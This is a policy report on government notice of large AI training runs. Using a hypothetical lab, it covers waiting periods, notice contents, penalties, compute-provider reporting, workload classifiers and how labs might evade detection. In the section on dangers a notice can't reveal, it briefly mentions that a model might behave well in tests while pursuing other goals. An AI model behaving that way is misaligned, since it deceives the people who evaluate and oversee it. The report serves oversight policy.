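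Drug trials have a waiting period of the same length. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a *clinical hold*, which it can do without going to court.

The FDA can decide so quickly because the drug already exists, and the application describes the exact substance and how it affected animals. A lab's closest equivalent to animal tests is its small experimental models, which predict a large model's average error quite well but its dangerous abilities much less reliably. Also, a drug can hurt someone at the first dose, whereas most of the danger from a model comes after training, when staff use it, someone steals it or the public gets access to it.

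Drug trials are therefore a better argument for a waiting period before internal use. If the example lab had to wait 30 days after its run ended on 26 November, staff could start using the model on 26 December instead of 1 December, and testers could examine the finished model during the wait.

A waiting period is also of little use unless the authority can act on problems it finds. At a minimum, it needs the power to demand answers and to ask a court to delay the training run.

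### A notice from the example lab

The full notice could fit on two pages. For the example lab, it might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, and a contact who answers day and night |
| Control | The founder, and every investor with 5 per cent or more |
| Planned compute | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the calculation behind it |
| Dates | Start on 1 September 2027, end on about 26 November |
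| Chips | 20,000, with the supplier and the data centre's location |
| Type of model | General-purpose, text and code, trained from scratch |
| Earlier evidence | Results of the lab's small experiments, and its forecast for the large model |
| Security | Who can reach the weights, and how the lab would notice a theft |
| Tests during training | At 10^25 FLOP (6 September), 5 × 10^25 (30 September) and 10^26 (28 October) |
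| Stopping the run | Who can order it, and on what results |
| Next steps | Internal use from 1 December 2027, release on 1 March 2028 |
| Safety framework | Attached, or the date when the lab expects to finish it |

A senior manager would sign the notice. New York's disclosure statement would contain only the entries on the company and its owners. The lab would need most of the other facts to run its project anyway. The entries on tests and stopping are the hardest to complete, and it is important for the authority to know if a lab can't complete them a month before training.

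The notice doesn't include the model's design, training data or code. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for descriptions of the data and training methods. These may help officials understand the technology, but they are much more sensitive and less urgent.

The notice should go only to a few officials and the government testers who need it. Under the 2024 draft rule, the Defense Production Act would have kept the reports confidential unless the president found that secrecy harmed national defence. Zach Stein-Perlman checked whether xAI kept the promises in its published framework, but outsiders couldn't do this with a notice that stayed fully secret. The authority could therefore publish the notice, without the security details, when the lab releases its model.

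### What an authority could do in 30 or 90 days

Thirty days is enough for a conversation and some checks. An official could compare the planned compute with the number of chips, confirm the rental with the supplier, and look into who controls the company. If the lab had no plan for tests during training, the official could introduce it to the government's testers at CAISI and agree on dates. Intelligence agencies could warn the lab about likely thieves. If the official found that forty people had full access to the weights, they could insist on a call with the lab that week.

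The deadlines in the 2024 draft rule would use up a 30-day notice period. If the bureau sent its questions on the day it received a notice, the answers could arrive on day 30. With another 14 days to fill in an incomplete answer and 7 to answer follow-up questions, the exchange could take 51 days even if officials always replied at once. The first filing should therefore include the important answers if notice is given only 30 days ahead.

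With 90 days, officials could visit the data centre, hire a team to try to break into the lab's network, and give the lab time to fix what the team found. If the lab refused, they could also go to court before the run began. Security benefits most from the longer period, because a lab can't replace weak systems in a few weeks and the weights become worth stealing before training ends.

A 90-day rule would require the example lab to file by 3 June 2027, two days after it signed its contract and two months before it knew the size of the run. The lab would have to either file a vague notice or start late. The two-step notice gives the authority most of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. The authority learns of the lab in early June, can start work on security immediately, and gets the details in August.

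### What happens to a lab that stays silent

The 2024 draft rule sets no penalty of its own. Under the same act, a company that wilfully ignores one of Commerce's compulsory surveys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. Managers might fear the prison term, but the fine is trivial next to a $150 million training run.

SB 1047's main penalty would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of training for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For the example lab, that would be up to $15 million and $45 million. But the penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety. If the lab had merely failed to send its protocol, the attorney general could have asked a court for an order, but probably not for that fine.

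McKernon and colleagues recommend fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, but a lab without revenue would owe nothing. A percentage of computing costs would suit young labs much better, as long as the fine applies to any failure to notify the government, even if no harm follows.

Belfield would go further and halt any run that a company hadn't reported, and possibly sanction the data centre too. A halt would hurt the example lab more than most fines, since ten idle days would cost it $17 million. It also seems fair, because the lab could end the halt by filing. But the authority would need another way to discover unreported runs, since the notice was meant to alert it to them.

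### Objections

Few training runs have exceeded 10^26 FLOP so far, though critics of early notice expect officials to be overwhelmed by reports of plans that come to nothing. Belfield expected each company to do a run of that size once or twice a year. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above the threshold by 2030 suggests that there could eventually be a hundred or so notices a year. If each took an official 40 hours, a hundred would need two or three full-time employees. By comparison, the two merger agencies receive about two thousand filings a year and investigate only a few per cent of them in depth.

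The shortage of staff is more serious than those figures suggest, because the work needs people who understand training runs and could earn far more at a lab. Even the EU's AI Office has only a small evaluation team, and most American states have nobody. Hadfield and colleagues see registration partly as a way for a government to build this expertise. That is reasonable, but the first notices would go to officials still learning to interpret them. A federal office, or one state's office acting for several, would have a better chance of hiring well than three separate offices.

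Notices could also expose trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from the size and date of a run, and a foreign spy would want to know where the chips are. The bureau called the information extremely sensitive, yet its draft would have had companies email their notices. The best protection is to collect little, use a secure channel, and leave out anything that would help someone copy the model.

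The fear that notice will turn into licensing has some basis, since several supporters hope it will. Belfield sets out the steps from one to the other, and Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licensing where lawmakers want it. McKernon and colleagues say their registry is not a "foot in the door". A legislature can limit the risk by stating in the law that the authority has no power to approve training runs, or by having the law expire after five years unless renewed. Neither would bind a later legislature. But the federal government held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 even without a notice law.

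Labs might also train abroad. The 2024 draft rule covered American citizens, anyone located in the US, and American companies, including their foreign branches. If a lab set up a separate company in another country and foreigners ran it, the rule might not have covered that company, because it is not a branch. Few labs would do that to avoid a two-page form, especially if their staff and investors were in California. They would have a much stronger reason to do it if they faced a 90-day wait or needed approval. A law can also cover foreign training runs by making notice a condition of selling the model at home, but this would not cover a model that the lab keeps for itself.

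In the United States, any compulsory report raises legal questions. The order ended before any court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could support general safety reporting. State laws can be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people from some kinds of forced speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California law that required it to report how it defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. In December 2025 the White House (2025) ordered an evaluation of state AI laws, partly to identify any that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosure.

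A notice limited to chips, dates and security would be easier to defend than most such reports because it contains facts, not opinions on a disputed subject, and goes to the government in confidence. The entries on forecasts and stopping conditions are closer to opinion and more open to challenge. A cautious legislature could make those entries optional, and the government would still learn that a training run was about to begin.

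### Dangers that a notice can't reveal

On 1 August 2027 the example lab's model doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether it will be able to help someone make a biological weapon, break into networks better than a skilled person, or behave well in tests while pursuing other goals. The lab's forecast may be honest and still wrong. An official reading the notice can judge the lab's preparations but not the model, which is the main reason approval before a first run would rest on weak evidence.

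Some risks also arise from choices the lab makes after giving notice, such as adding months of reinforcement learning, giving the model new tools, or running ten thousand copies of it at once. Notice doesn't help with strong models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The authority can prepare for some of these dangers by asking for further reports at set points. The tests in the example lab's notice would give the authority a first look at the model on 6 September and better looks on 30 September and 28 October. A second notice before internal use could then include actual results. If the October tests showed a dangerous ability, the lab and the authority would have about a month before the run ended to improve security and decide who, if anyone, should use the model on 1 December.

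## Reports from cloud companies and other suppliers

A duty to give notice works only if the lab knows about it and obeys. But a lab that doesn't give notice still needs chips, and if it rents them, at least one other company knows about the order. On 1 June 2027, the example lab may be unknown to every regulator, but its compute provider has just agreed to supply 20,000 chips for a run that starts in three months.

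Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, would have governments use compute providers the way they already use banks and airlines, which check their customers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse service. For the example lab, the procedure could look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | During negotiations, the provider checks who runs the lab, who owns it and how it will pay |
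| 1 June | They sign the contract, and the provider compares the order with a reporting threshold of 6,300 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in six months |
| 16 June | The provider's report is due, if the law allows 15 days |
| Late June | An official calls the lab and explains its duties |
| 1 September | The run begins |

The report could list only the lab's name and owners, the number and type of chips, the data centre, and the delivery dates. The provider needs all of this for the contract anyway, and it doesn't have to know what the lab will train. Even a report filed on the last day would reach the authority 77 days before the run. After the call, the lab couldn't claim it had never heard of the rules, and officials could check the lab's own notice against the provider's report.

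No law in force requires such a report. The closest rules are all American:

| Rule | Who has to act | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| Draft customer-identification rule, January 2024 | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A large training run by a foreign customer | No final version publicly known |
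| California's SB 1047 | Operators of large clusters | Enough compute for a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Data centres abroad and chip exporters | About 760 H100 chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Cluster reports and the 10^20 threshold

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the holder of a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement applied to machines in one data centre connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Some accounts give 300 gigabits, the figure in the Commerce Department's draft rule of September 2024. No later federal rule is known to have restored this requirement.

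Because the order, like the later draft, left the precision of the arithmetic open, the example lab's cluster could fall on either side of the 10^20 threshold. With rounded peak speeds for NVIDIA's GB300:

| Arithmetic | Peak of one chip (operations per second) | Peak of 20,000 chips | Compared with 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^19 | Half |
| 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 | 10^20 | Equal |
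| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^20 | Three times |

At 40 per cent of its cluster's 16-bit peak, the lab needs 6 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 58 days to reach 10^26. A cluster with a 16-bit peak of 10^20 FLOP per second would need about 3 and 29 days at the same utilisation. On the 16-bit reading, the order therefore covered clusters that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month, but not the lab's cluster, which would take about two. It would also have excluded the first Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s fall about 1 per cent short of the threshold.

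A threshold meant to find young labs should specify the numerical precision and be about six times lower, because the 6,300 chips in the procedure above have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the other problem, which is that the order didn't require a cluster's holder to name its tenants. If the order had still applied in 2026, SpaceX would have had to report Colossus 2's existence, location and computing power, but not that Reflection AI was about to use its chips.

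### Customer checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a rule that would have revealed the tenant's name only if the tenant was foreign. American cloud companies would have had to collect basic details from every customer and verify the identity of foreign ones. If a deal with a foreign customer "could result in" a large training run, the company would have had 15 days to report the expected compute, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the security of the model's weights. The example lab would have appeared in a report by 16 June if it were foreign, but in no report if it were American.

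Parts of the draft would work well in a domestic rule. It would have treated a provider as knowing what a customer was doing if the provider had deliberately avoided finding out. An American company's investment in a foreign lab could have been reportable if made partly in computing credits, and so could an ordinary contract that later led to a large training run.

The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. For a year's rental of 20,000 chips at $3.60 per chip-hour, that would be about $1.26 billion. A compute provider would take a penalty of that size much more seriously than the $1 million fines in the state AI laws.

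Commerce can't simply extend the draft to American labs, because the draft relies on emergency powers against foreign threats. Heim and colleagues recommend including domestic customers, but Congress or a state would probably have to pass a law to include them. President Trump rescinded the order behind the draft's training reports, but Commerce could still finish the other half, the identity checks, because they come from an order he signed himself on 19 January 2021.

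SB 1047 did cover domestic customers. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to shut down the customer's resources, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But the operator had to give its records to the attorney general only on request, and an attorney general who didn't know a lab existed would have no reason to request them. California left the cluster duties out of SB 53.

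Customer checks returned in November 2026 as an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes data centres abroad and chip exporters investigate whether customers have owners in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Supplying such a customer with a significant amount of computing power now requires a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

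This export rule weakens the objection that checking customers is impractical, because the government now expects such checks for orders far smaller than the example lab's. However, it doesn't require a data centre to tell anyone that an American lab has rented 20,000 chips. The details may still change, since public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. Providers know which chips a customer rents and for how many hours because they bill for this use, and a customer can hardly falsify it. They also measure the cluster's power use and the traffic between its machines, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. They normally can't inspect the customer's code or data, so they can't tell whether a lab has run its promised safety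 tests or what data it is using to train the model.

The example lab's cloud bill gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. The lab's 20,000 chips can perform about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP over six months, which the lab could use to train one model, train hundreds or serve customers.

Measurements of a cluster can help distinguish a large pre-training run from a service for customers. In a large pre-training run, tens of thousands of chips stay steadily busy and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. In a cluster that serves customers, activity should rise and fall with demand during the day, and the cluster should constantly send answers over the internet.

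Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than pre-training because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, as it would when serving customers, and may use outside tools. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably detect large-scale pre-training, but their evidence dates from before reinforcement learning used so much of a model's compute.

Researchers have also trained classifiers, programs that infer the type of work from such measurements. One group reached 95 per cent accuracy on AI workloads from ten model architectures, using data from a computing centre at MIT. Heim and colleagues point out that the result may not carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware.

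Even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads a year, 10 of them frontier runs, and the classifier gets 5 per cent of each group wrong. It would flag 9 or 10 of the frontier runs and about 50 other workloads, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

Customers might also try to fool the classifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a lab spreads its training across providers. However, changing how the chips work or communicate to disguise a training run usually slows it.

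A provider can make a first report without any of this technology, because the size of the order is enough. The measurements are more useful later, for checking what the customer has declared. If the example lab said it would use the chips only to serve its own customers, but all 20,000 ran steadily for weeks with almost no outside traffic, the provider would have good reason to ask questions.

### What two contracts revealed

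Anyone who read the news in June 2026 could have worked out that Reflection was about to rent enough chips for a frontier run. At $3.60 per chip-hour, $150 million a month pays for about 57,000 chips. The number would fall below 6,300 only if the price were above $32 per chip-hour. The news came at least six months before the larger model that Reflection plans for early 2027.

SpaceX knew more than the newspapers did, including the exact number of chips, how they were connected and when Reflection could start using them. A report from SpaceX would have accurately described what Reflection could do with the chips. But SpaceX couldn't know whether Reflection would do a frontier run, and Beam, the first model released after the deal, didn't need one.

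It is harder for outsiders to tell whether Recursive Superintelligence's contract with Amazon exceeds the threshold. At the same price, $410 million buys about 114 million chip-hours. Spread evenly, that is about 6,500 chips over two years, just above the threshold, or about 4,300 over three years, which is below it. The contract is publicly described as "multi-year", which could mean either. Amazon could check the order to find out.

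An authority with no legal powers should at least read the newspapers, which is a free way to find some new labs. But it would miss every contract that a lab and its supplier keep confidential, and a lab that wants to avoid attention will ask for confidentiality.

### Labs that own their chips

xAI built Colossus itself, so no separate compute provider could have reported its order. A rule could treat such a lab as its own provider, as Heim and colleagues suggest, but then the authority would again depend on the lab to report itself.

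The chip maker would still know who bought 100,000 chips, and the electricity company would know who asked for a very large connection. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, even the example lab's cluster draws around 40 megawatts. But Ansari notes that power use alone doesn't show whether a site is training AI or running, for example, a climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often detecting AI training this way gives a false alarm. A report from the chip maker would therefore be much more informative than one from the electricity company.

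Chips that count their own operations would cover both owned and rented clusters. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years for them to become widespread enough. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would be widespread enough in late 2031 at the earliest, so they won't help with the example lab.

### Split orders and foreign data centres

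A lab could try to avoid the 6,300-chip threshold by renting 5,000 chips from each of four providers. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large payment to avoid an automatic report. Splitting is harder with chips, because chips working on the same model constantly exchange data, and links between different companies' data centres are much slower than links inside one. If the lab used only one provider's 5,000 chips, it would need about 231 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 58 days using all 20,000.

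However, labs can train a model across several sites, and the techniques are improving. The best protection is for every provider to report orders above a much lower threshold, perhaps 1,000 chips, in the same format. The authority could then add up the orders from each customer and its affiliates. The November export rule already counts linked data centres together.

A lab might also rent the same chips through a series of short contracts. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At the example lab's speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, so a warning at half that amount would come on 30 September. That is too late to give notice before training, but it would reveal a lab whose individual orders all looked harmless.

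**Foreign data centres** are a bigger gap. The January 2024 draft excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies and didn't cover foreign-owned providers abroad. Reflection's second supplier, Nebius, is Dutch. If Nebius provided the chips from Europe through a European company, an American reporting law like the draft wouldn't apply, and the EU has no equivalent.

The November export rule suggests a way around this, because it follows American chip technology into other countries' data centres. The government could in principle use the same approach to require reports on large customers. Foreign governments might resent this more than they resent a check for Chinese owners, since the reports would give Washington a list of their own AI companies. An agreement to exchange reports would be easier to defend, but would take longer.

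### Privacy and suppliers with a stake in the lab

A report on customers, chips and dates reveals no code, training data or user conversations. The January 2024 draft would have required much more, including payment card numbers and the time of every administrative login. Those details might help trace a hacker, but they add little when the customer is a company signing a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

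The lab may have better reasons to worry about its provider than about the government. SpaceX rents chips to Reflection and owns xAI. Amazon rents chips to Recursive and runs Anthropic's largest data centre. If the law made these companies ask what each customer was training, they could collect a competitor's plans and claim that the law required it. The provider's report should therefore cover only what the lab ordered, and the lab should send its technical plans directly to the authority.

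A provider that owns part of a lab has the opposite incentive. It gains if the lab grows quickly, so it may be reluctant to draw official attention to the lab. A numerical threshold makes such favours difficult, because the provider has to report every order above the threshold and an auditor can check the contracts. A duty to report anything "suspicious" would leave too much to the provider's judgement.

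Providers could also help enforce a notice rule. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government. The example lab would then have to show a receipt before the run on 1 September. The receipt should confirm only that the notice arrived, or the rule would become an approval requirement. Idle chips are expensive, so the lab would have a strong incentive to give notice. But a provider that withheld chips by mistake would cost the lab just as much, so the law would need a quick way to correct such mistakes.

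### Funding rounds

Labs raise money before they get chips, so an authority could look for new labs even earlier by checking fundraising records. American companies that raise money privately often have to file a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale of securities. It lists the directors, the executives and the amount raised, but not how many chips the company will rent. Some start-ups use a different legal exemption and don't file one.

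Funding is a weak signal even when it is public. A threshold of $500 million raised would have flagged Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab, Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil, none of which is known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. It would also miss a lab inside a rich company, because such a lab may never need outside investors.

If the example lab files a Form D, the form is due on 16 April 2027, two months before the provider's report. A large funding round is enough reason for an official to write to the lab about its plans, but not to impose safety duties, since the lab may never train a large model.
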